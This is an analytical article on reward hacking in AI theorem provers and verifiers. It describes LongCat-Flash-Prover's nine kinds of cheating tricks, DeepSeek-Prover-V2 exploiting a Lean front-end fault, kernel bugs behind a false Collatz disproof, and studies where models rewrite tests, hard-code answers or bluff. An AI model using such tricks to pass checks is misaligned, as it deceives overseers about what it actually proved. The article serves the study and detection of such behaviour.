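Lean's front end reads the source text, works out what each symbol means and runs the tactics, which are small programs that build parts of a proof. It then passes the kernel a proof term, a fully explicit version of the proof. Users can extend the front end with their own notation, commands and tactics, which can run arbitrary code while Lean reads the file. A submitted proof can therefore contain code that changes how Lean handles the rest of the file.

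A theorem's meaning also depends on the text around it. Suppose the task is to prove that every number in a certain set is even. If the prover can edit the definition of "even" to cover all numbers, the task becomes trivial, though the theorem's wording hasn't changed.

Some tactics settle a question by compiling a program with Lean's compiler and running it, and the kernel accepts the answer as an axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that anyone who allows these tactics has to trust the whole compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of False.

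| Layer | Typical failure | Would a perfect kernel catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Lean reports no error, but the theorem never reached the kernel | No |
| Text around the theorem | The proof is valid, but of an altered statement or with extra assumptions | No |
| Compiler-backed tactics | A compiled program gives a wrong answer, which the kernel takes on trust | No |
| Kernel | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | Yes |

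A check mark on the screen is weaker evidence than it looks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts substrings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

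### A pass rate that rose too fast

In March 2026 the Chinese company Meituan published LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. Meituan trained it partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward for proofs that passed an automatic check. According to the company's paper, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply around the 80th step.

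The team found that the model was cheating. The check established only that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file. Legitimate proofs often need some of that freedom to import libraries and prove helper lemmas, but it also let the model change what the theorem meant or how Lean processed it.

The team sorted the tricks into nine categories:

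- Four change what has to be proved: tampering with the theorem, redefining background concepts, altering prerequisite definitions, and injecting local instances, which can replace the standard meaning of a symbol.
- Two add premises: introducing unproven assumptions, and adding global variables that carry extra conditions.
- Three interfere with Lean's processing: ending compilation early, modifying Lean's syntax or its programmable parts, and bypassing safety checks.

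To detect them, the team wrote a program that converts the original problem and the submitted file into syntax trees, which show the structure of the code, and compares the two. It added this structural check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. It then had the affected model and the repaired one write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

| Checks passed | Affected model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
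|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The file also passes the structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The affected model looked far better than the repaired one by the old standard, but was 21 percentage points worse by the new standard. Comparing the theorem with the original removed only 4 of the affected model's 1,003 compiling proofs, while the structural check removed another 713.

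The table can't establish that cheating reduced the model's mathematical ability. It has no figures for step 80, so the affected model may have got worse after that point, or the repaired model may have improved while the affected one stayed the same. The test also measured what each model submitted, not what it could have proved. Once a model has learned a trick that nearly always works, it gains little extra reward from writing an honest proof, even if it still can. A better test of lost ability would be to stop rewarding the trick and measure how quickly the honest proofs came back.

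Whatever happened to the model's ability, it could learn little more from the faulty reward once the trick had made rewards so common. The model learns from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. At a pass rate of 97.9%, only about 16% of groups of eight, the size Tan used, would include both, assuming that all tasks are equally easy.

Retraining did not completely remove the problem. Of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the older checks, 203 still failed the structural check. Some may result from behavior the model had learned by step 80, and others may be harmless proofs that a strict comparison rejects.

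### A front-end fault that looked like a skill

A year earlier, a trained prover had benefited from a different kind of fault, and its developers at first mistook the results for a discovery. DeepSeek trained two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both learned from a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for the rest.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (April 2025) tested a small and a large model on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. The small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. Its proofs often used certain lemmas about the sizes of sets that the large model never used. The paper suggests, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that using these lemmas helped the small model with a particular class of problems.

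Those lemmas could help trigger a fault in Lean's front end. A Lean tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma could leave a placeholder in the proof instead of completing a step. Lean normally warns the user about placeholders. But if the theorem also contained a certain kind of error, Lean stopped processing it before it reached the kernel, and showed neither the warning nor the error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three affected proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one from the miniF2F benchmark and two from PutnamBench.

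Lean developer Kim Morrison, in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), called this a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the apparent proof of False to prove anything else. The distinction matters to mathematicians, who build on earlier results and would soon notice that a theorem was missing. It makes no difference in a training run that rewards the model as soon as Lean reports no errors, because the model gets the same reward whether an error message was lost or the kernel is broken.

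The paper's results contained a warning sign. On miniF2F, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 79.9% of problems when it reasoned at length first and 73.2% when it did not. On PutnamBench, it solved more problems without long reasoning (23) than with it (11). It also beat the large model there, 23 to 16, when neither used long reasoning. Neither reversal proves that anything was wrong, but successes like these from the weaker prover deserve extra suspicion.

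The effect on the published scores may have been small. In another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute expected the miniF2F result to change by only one solution, less than a percentage point. Rute was more worried about PutnamBench, because the small model used the suspicious lemmas so often there, and asked DeepSeek to recheck all its proofs.

### How many successes survive an audit?

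In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) reran the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench and audited the results. They compared independent attempts at each problem against a tree search, which breaks a problem into steps and spends more effort on the steps that have led to accepted proofs.

They usually checked that a proof compiled and that its source did not contain `sorry`, Lean's word for an unfinished step. For the audit, they also had Lean list every axiom each accepted theorem depended on. An unfinished step appears in this list as a special axiom, even if the source doesn't contain the word `sorry`.

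| Method and attempts per problem | Passed the usual check | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent successes were unfinished proofs. With independent attempts, quadrupling the budget added five apparent successes, but the audit removed four more than before, so only one more problem was actually solved.

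Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false successes to the tree search, and their figures support that view. With 128 attempts, the search found 2.5 times as many genuine proofs as independent sampling and 2.4 times as many false ones. With 32 attempts, the search increased false proofs by a larger factor than genuine ones, but these are small counts from single runs.

The model seems to have mattered more. Vamshi and Yang ran two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, with the same version of Lean. They audited every accepted proof in the same way and found none that depended on an unfinished step. The false successes came only from DeepSeek's model, and only on PutnamBench. This suggests that a fault in Lean corrupts a prover's results only if the prover has also learned to trigger it, most likely in training.

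Accounts differ on how long the fault lasted. Morrison placed it in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues placed it in versions before 4.20.0. Vamshi and Yang saw it in 4.15.0. These may be two related faults, because in the original case Lean dropped the theorem, but in Vamshi and Yang's runs the theorem existed and Lean listed the missing step among its axioms.

A list of the axioms a proof uses won't show that someone has changed a definition, because the altered theorem can have a complete proof. It also won't show that the kernel has accepted an invalid step.

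### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps, and Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent proof checker, both accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, and released a corrected version the same day.

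The fault was that the kernel failed to check some parameters of nested inductive types. These are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have this fault but had an unrelated one, and Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both. Someone else had already reported the second fault, and nanoda's developers had only recently fixed it.

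Two checkers written by different people are good protection against accidents. If an honest but mistaken proof had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each checker, it would have a 1 in a million chance of passing both. That calculation doesn't apply to someone who knows a fault in each checker and can exploit both in the same proof. Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, did not help either. The Lean Language Reference explains that faults of this kind affect Comparator too unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

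The Collatz fault was one of several that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes more:

| Date of fix | Kind of fault | Did other tools catch or avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hostile code running alongside the kernel could make it accept a false proof | Comparator was unaffected |
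| 28 July | The kernel failed to check parts of some nested types | Comparator did not; nanoda did not, because of its own fault |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on its earlier answers | Nanoda caught it |
| 21 August | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | Nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | A memory error in the software that the kernel runs on | Nanoda was unaffected |

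Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the equality fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for it. OpenAI's models also generated an exploit for the fault about propositions. There, a single false proof got past two checkers without a separate trick for each, which is another way for checkers to fail together. Lean's developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, does not have this second fault.

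Many proof assistants besides Lean have had soundness bugs, including Isabelle, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* AI has made these bugs easier to find. "This is going to keep happening," commented Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as quoted in a security advisory on Openwall (2026).

Kumar deliberately built a proof to fool the checkers, so the Collatz episode shows what a determined search can find, not what a prover finds first when it is only searching for proofs that will be accepted. LongCat-Flash-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were doing that ordinary kind of search, and their known tricks used the text around the theorem and the front end, without needing a kernel fault. These two cases fit the expectation that a prover will use an easy fault in an outer layer before a difficult one in the kernel, but two cases are not many, and newer models are much better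 at finding bugs.

### A bet on whether a false proof will escape notice

After the Collatz episode, two specialists in formal methods made a public bet of $256, with the winnings going to charity. One of them wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof on the Lean community's chat server. The flaw can be either a subtle misstatement or a fault in Lean.

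Both expect more faults in Lean, and both expect AI systems to exploit them. They disagree about how quickly people will notice.

Someone with about eight years of experience in formal methods expects a false proof to survive, and argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to train models on theorem proving. The companies want tasks with automatic checks for reinforcement learning, and theorem proving is among the best available. But reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. If a company rewards proofs that satisfy both Lean and a second model watching for cheating, the training favors proofs that fool both, and a model that learns to write them may fool people too. It is also unclear whether OpenAI searched for all the faults it reported or found some of them because a model in training had exploited them. Computer security gives little reason for confidence,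 because attackers keep finding methods that nobody had considered, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips.

The other bettor, who writes and reviews the programs that extend Lean, is betting that the community will catch a false proof in time. Lean lets its users inspect a proof at every stage of processing, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to cause problems at another stage. For example, if someone writes out the malformed data type from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean's front end reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Tricks that alter Lean's behavior also need unusual commands, which reviewers can search for. If reviewers suspect the kernel, they can export the proof to a file that contains no executable code and examine it safely.

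The second bettor worries most that a model can hide a small exploit in a hundred million lines of Lean, where it would be much harder to find than in a short proof. Automatic inspection can handle a proof that long, but only if someone has thought to write the right test. The second bettor also admits having thought less about misstated theorems, which could decide the bet even if Lean itself has no fault.

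The Collatz case does not clearly favor either side of the bet. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and Gopinathan's report, longer than the bet requires. But that includes time before experts looked closely, and those who reviewed the proof could reportedly tell it was cheating. Kumar also had little reason to hide the trick well, since the aim was to make a point about the checkers. Training a model to get past reviewers would reward hiding it. The bet runs into the second half of 2027.

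## Do degenerate solutions really come first?

Most of the cases so far show only what a prover submitted or how often it earned a reward, not whether it found the shortcut before an intended solution. The claim about order is that, on a task with both kinds of solution, the search will reach a degenerate one before an intended one because the degenerate one is easier to prove. The closest experiments, all from 2026, test parts of this claim.

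### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would use tasks with a known degenerate solution and a known intended one. The experimenter would run the same search many times on each task and count the attempts until the first solution of each kind. Runs that found only one kind would have to stay in the data, because dropping them would hide the tasks where the intended solution is too hard to find. To test whether ease of proof explains the order, the experimenter would compare the shortest known proofs of the two solutions and check whether the difference in length predicts which solution is found first.

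Suppose a model's attempts are independent, and each has probability d of being a degenerate solution and g of being an intended one. The chance that a degenerate solution comes first is then

d / (d + g)

If d is 2% and g is 20%, a degenerate solution comes first only 9% of the time. Training could still make it the model's usual answer later, so a test has to record both which kind of solution came first and which kind the model ends up giving most often.

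It also needs a way to recognize degenerate solutions that doesn't depend on the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training record of prompts, answers and the checker's verdicts has the same statistical distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so nobody can tell from such a record alone which kind of solution came first.

The most suitable data come from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, who logged 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would judge the solution but did not show it. The model could write its own version, and the reward accepted a pass from that. Deng and colleagues labeled each of more than 19 million answers as correct, a hack or something else. They also sampled each problem hundreds of times before training, so their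 data could provide estimates of d and g. (Their "hack" label is a little broader than "degenerate", because it includes working programs that come with a harmful test function.)

Deng and colleagues measured when hacks became dominant, defining the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach this point. The order of the problems also mattered. The researchers used a simulator to choose four promising orderings of the same problems. In real training runs, these delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems brought the onset forward, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where correct answers were too rare to compete with hacks.

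In a second set of runs, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary but faulty attempts. Those with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually became the most common.

Other definitions of onset have the same limitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates onset to when the reward has diverged from a cleaner score and the shortcut is common among high-scoring answers. The first shortcut may have appeared long before then.

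### A case where the shortcut comes first

The best evidence for the claim comes from Boat Race, a small game in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple environments from 2017. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these environments. An agent in Boat Race earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow.

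Çağatan and Zhao trained four models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. All of them found the back-and-forth trick immediately, and none ever sampled completing laps. The two largest reached a reward of about 22, but their hidden score, which measures progress around the track, ended near 0 out of a maximum of about 50.

The trick earned no more reward than completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an average reward of 24. The trained models apparently settled on the trick because it takes only two moves, while a lap takes many. In another environment, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

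The order also depends on the searcher, since the larger model went around the track first in the same environment and under the same reward. The standard prompts did not state the goal, which may have made the trick more attractive. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

Boat Race doesn't require any proofs. The experiment supports the idea that a search finds short behavior first, which is related to the claim about short proofs but different from it.

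### Shortcuts that appear late

In other experiments, models turned to shortcuts after the intended solution became hard to find. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested only whether the answer labeled each train in the task correctly, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

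To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule. Both checks are automatic tests on a finite set of trains, and neither proves that a rule works for all trains.

Shortcuts did grow with difficulty. Across all the models, 40 appeared in the first ten levels and 458 in the next ten. GPT-5 Nano produced about three-quarters of them. The table shows its results and those of GPT-5 Mini at its highest reasoning setting, as shares of 250 tasks in each group of levels:

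| Levels | Nano: real rules | Nano: shortcuts | Mini: real rules | Mini: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 6–10 | 74% | 15% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 11–15 | 12% | 59% | 74% | 9% |
| 16–20 | 3% | 74% | 44% | 24% |

This pattern fits the claim. On the easiest tasks, a real rule may be no longer than a list of trains. On the hardest tasks, finding the rule takes far more work, but making the list is still simple, so a search biased toward easy answers should switch from rules to lists.

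Two other results fit less well with the idea that degenerate solutions come first. When Helff and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini more time to reason, its shortcuts rose from 0 at the lowest setting to 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. If the model had reached the list before the rule, the list should have taken the least reasoning to find. At the lowest setting, the model solved only 8% of the hardest tasks, yet it submitted wrong rules and never a list that passed.

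Difficulty alone did not produce shortcuts either. GPT-4o solved almost none of the tasks above level 10 and never used a shortcut. Among the models whose training is public, OLMo-3 32B used none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained for longer with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, used 13. Each model gave one answer per task, so these counts cannot show which kind of answer it considered first.

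Helff and colleagues also tracked how shortcuts developed during training, using two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They rewarded one copy with the original check and the other with the stricter check that renames the trains. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the stricter one leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the second copy. The first copy therefore got better at finding real rules before shortcuts became common, although a few early shortcuts would not have shown up in the averages.

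Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found a similar result in a different setting. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and could edit both the file containing their answer and the file containing the test. Rewriting the test to always return True would have worked on every problem, yet only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on the test's result. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

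The researchers also collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini to use as training examples. When o4-mini could not find a correct solution, it occasionally cheated, using the shortcut as a last resort.

### An unproved claim against an honest answer

The experiment closest to formal proof also compares an easy answer with a harder one, but it varies the reward for each. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model receives facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and must decide whether a given goal follows from them. It can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list exactly.

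The reward has a deliberate loophole that pays b for the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. This imitates a common problem with code, where tests can show that a program is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. If the goal does not follow, "derivable" is false and cannot be proved, but it still earns b every time. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff. The honest answer earns r only if the model's list is right, which happens with probability p.

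A search for the easiest paid answer would always choose the bluff, because it needs no evidence. Training compares average rewards instead. Suppose a group of n answers to an underivable problem contains k bluffs and n − k honest attempts. The expected average reward is

(k · b + (n − k) · p · r) / n

The bluff's advantage is b minus this average:

((n − k) / n) · (b − p · r)

Training therefore favors the bluff if b is greater than p · r, and the honest answer if b is smaller. For example, one model's lists were right 66% of the time, so p = 0.66. With b = 1 and r = 1.39, an honest attempt averages 0.92, so training favors the bluff. Raising r to 1.62 brings the average to 1.07, and training should then favor the honest answer.

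Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions, four using Datalog, two using code and one using school mathematics. In the mathematics condition, the guaranteed reward went to "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing on most problems, although in some runs it temporarily bluffed more often. This happened because "derivable" is the right answer to some problems, and learning to give it on those also made the model more likely to give it where it was wrong.

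Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model's lists could improve in time. At p · r / b = 0.95, four runs first drifted towards bluffing and then returned to between 68% and 85% honest answers. Training had raised the share of correct lists from 77% to about 87%, which brought p · r above b. In a control, honest answers received the same average reward, but it was assigned at random, whether or not the list was right. This removed the incentive to improve the lists, and all four models ended up bluffing.

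The Datalog models started out 99% honest in one case and 94% in another because earlier training had taught them the task. They therefore gave the intended answer first and switched to the bluff only when it earned more reward. The experiment was designed to start this way, so it doesn't show what an untrained model would find first. When only valid evidence earned reward, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

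Only the Datalog conditions involve formal proofs. In the code conditions, the model had to find an input on which a faulty program fails, and the checker ran the program to confirm it. When the reward for honesty was too large in those runs, with p · r at three times b, the two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs faulty. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run.

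### Training amplifies what it rewards

The threshold suggests another explanation for many of the earlier cases. Ordinary pass-or-fail scoring gives a shortcut the same reward as honest work, so r equals b. The honest answer can then beat a shortcut that never fails only if p is greater than 1, which is impossible. (This holds for the version of group-based training that Bottman and Oblomkov used. The standard version divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which can move the threshold.) A reliable shortcut has the advantage as soon as it appears alongside honest attempts, even if it appears late.

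Suppose a model makes honest attempts 99% of the time and uses a shortcut 1% of the time. Honest attempts succeed half the time and the shortcut always succeeds. If each update multiplies the weight of a behavior by e raised to 0.1 times its average reward, the shortcut gains about 5% on honest attempts per update and catches up after 92 updates. The model would have found plenty of intended solutions first, but someone who looked only at the end of training would see mostly shortcuts.

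Moya and colleagues worked out a more general condition for shortcuts to make up a growing share of accepted answers. They divide answers into shortcuts (H), correct answers (G) and rejected answers (N). For each group, s is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest, and q is the share of shortcuts among accepted answers. That share grows exactly when

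(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures how much learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes shortcuts more or less likely relative to correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so shortcuts that are already common tend to reinforce themselves. The condition doesn't depend on which kind of answer came first.

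In a simple simulation, correctness rose when shortcuts initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits. Their checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that ended in the right two. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Because they had taught the model the shortcut beforehand, the experiment measures how training amplifies a shortcut, not whether a model discovers one. It also used an automatic check rather than proofs.

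*Countdown-Code* shows that a small share of cheating examples can teach a model to cheat. About 1.2% of the solutions collected from o4-mini cheated. After learning from the full set, several models that had previously resisted cheating began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, cheating began earlier when a larger share of the examples cheated.

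The rise in LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate around step 80 also fits this account, as do the empty specifications that models wrote for Dafny programs. In both cases, the published figures show that the reward made a shortcut more common, but not whether the shortcut appeared before any genuine solution.

### Common faults and memorable failures

If weak specifications were common, degenerate solutions would also be frequent, even if the search did not prefer short proofs. But a weak check does not always lead to a shortcut. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role. With only 124,416 possible requests, a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision and score an explanation from 0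 to 1 by how well it cited them. The researchers then replaced this score with seven kinds of faulty check. The exact score is a calculation, and the model never had to write a proof.

One faulty check rewarded an explanation if the cited features were enough to determine the decision. All ten features together are always enough, so citing them all was a trivial solution, much like the empty list in sorting. The model moved towards it, and in one run the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In another run, the faulty check scored the final explanations at 0.94, while their exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.87. A check that rewarded citing relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones also led the model to pad its explanations with extra features.

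The other faults did not produce padding. A check that tested only whether the model named the right decision gave full marks almost immediately. It accepted good and bad explanations alike, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps, and the model's exact score barely moved. Random errors made the explanations worse without giving the model a trick to learn. A check based on an outdated policy did almost no harm, because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

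Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first faulty check in ten more runs. The check lowered the exact score in all of them, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. In one model, better preparation before training increased the drop from a negligible 0.02 to 0.09. Here the more capable starting model exploited the check more, whereas among the GPT-5 models the weaker ones relied more on shortcuts.

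Reporting can make shortcuts look more frequent than they are. People are more likely to write about a sorting program that returns an empty list than one that sorts correctly. Suppose 950 of 1,000 searches end in an intended solution and 50 in a degenerate one. If people write up 1% of the first group and half of the second, about 72% of the published cases will be degenerate. Research on reward hacking adds to this bias because researchers need environments with loopholes to study it. Deng's programming problems and Moya's digit task both contained a loophole by design, so we cannot infer from their rates of cheating how often it happens elsewhere.

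### Language models do not search by proof length

A language model samples answers according to what it learned in training, so it doesn't necessarily try the shortest proofs first. The cheating models in *Countdown-Code* did not all choose the simplest shortcut. Rewriting the test is arguably the simplest, because the same edit works on every problem. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never rewrote the test. Instead, it changed the target number to match an expression it could already compute. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first seen the examples from o4-mini, rewrote the test in almost every case. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples had taught it both a tendency to cheat and a particular way of doing it.

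More samples can still reveal a rare shortcut. If a model uses a shortcut in one of every 1,000 attempts, the shortcut has about a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. Deng and colleagues found that larger groups could make hacking start earlier, and suggest that this higher chance of sampling a rare shortcut is the reason. The effect depends on how likely the model is to try the shortcut, which may have little to do with how long the shortcut's proof is.

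### What happens when the statement is tight

The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are hard to explain if proof search generally tends toward degenerate solutions. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It implies that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Both proofs have Lean versions.

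Other long-standing problems were solved in the same year. A talk announcement by Dana Moshkovitz, which Aaronson posted in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which also has a Lean version. The conjecture states that, given a system of simple equations in which some assignment satisfies 99% of them, finding an assignment that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. In August, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

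One of the ten was a problem about repeated quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016 after proving a weaker result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls trying GPT 5.5 on it about a month earlier, without much progress. GPT 5.5 did not produce a trivial proof, and the stronger system later solved the problem.

Software verification has produced similar results on a larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A library that did nothing could satisfy many such properties, but Claude had to prove them about existing code. In some cases it found and patched bugs before completing the proof. The guarantees are limited. For one library, the proof rules out memory errors only in single-threaded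 test programs with inputs up to a set size.

These successes are consistent with the narrow claim about order, but they count against the broader idea that proof search tends to produce useless results. When the statement is right and the checker is sound, search order affects only how long the search takes.

Successes are also more likely to make the news than failed attempts, so the reported successes do not show how often proof search works. The first results of FrontierMath Erdős, where four of the five models solved nothing, are more informative because they include the failures.

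## How can a degenerate solution be caught before it is accepted?

A search can return only solutions that the specification allows and the checker accepts, so a shortcut is easiest to remove before the search begins.

### Contradictions and counterexamples

Most theorems have the form H → C, with hypotheses H and conclusion C. Before anyone tries to prove a theorem, a prover can try to derive a contradiction from H, which would show that the theorem is vacuous. It can also try to disprove the theorem by finding a counterexample, a case in which H is true and C is false.

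*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the informal theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded.) Only one version is right. Another leaves out the requirement that the set be non-empty, so the empty set is a counterexample and the negation test catches the mistake. The third is true but trivial. It requires only that for every point y there be a point x where the function is at least as large, and x = y always works. It passes both tests because its hypotheses are consistent and it has no counterexample. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of machine-written formalizations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

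The negation test roughly doubles the proving work. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B two attempts at each statement and its negation, and records the statement as proved, refuted or inconclusive. A weak prover will leave many faulty statements in the inconclusive group.

A prover can test a theorem by keeping its hypotheses and trying to prove that its conclusion is false. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a case where this worked. The theorem's hypotheses forced four primes to add up to 17, but its conclusion gave the sum as 190, and the prover proved the conclusion false. If a prover can prove both the conclusion and its negation from the same hypotheses, the hypotheses contradict each other. Negating the whole theorem would not reveal this, because a vacuous theorem is true and so its negation can't be proved. But negating only the conclusion misses theorems that are false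 in some cases and true in others. For example, "every integer x satisfies x² > x" fails for 0 and 1, but the prover can't prove "every integer x satisfies x² ≤ x" because that is false too.

A contradiction among the hypotheses can be hard to find directly. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, instead take a finished proof, replace the conclusion with a placeholder that has no known properties, and check whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This test resembles the vacuity tests that hardware engineers developed in the 1990s.

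The test caught a mistake in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase. That quarter contains zeros with real parts as close to 0 as you like, so no zero has the smallest real part, and the hypotheses contradict each other. Every other method that Mei and Douglas compared accepted the statement, including direct checks by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

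The vacuity checks can raise false alarms. On three outside datasets, they flagged 39 statements. The datasets already labeled 13 of these as incorrect, expert review found defects in 5 more, and the other 21 were false alarms. Two of the datasets had no proofs, so on those the checks could only detect statements that trivial methods prove, and some good statements follow immediately from definitions. The placeholder test can also miss a contradiction, because a proof may use the conclusion in the ordinary way even though the hypotheses are inconsistent.

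### Programs that do nothing

For a programming task, the simplest test is to submit a few useless programs, such as ones that return 0, an empty list, or their input unchanged. If any of them verifies, either the specification is too weak or the task is that easy, and someone should find out which. The same programs work for thousands of tasks. They would have shown that the Cowbell Packing specification was too weak before any model trained on it.

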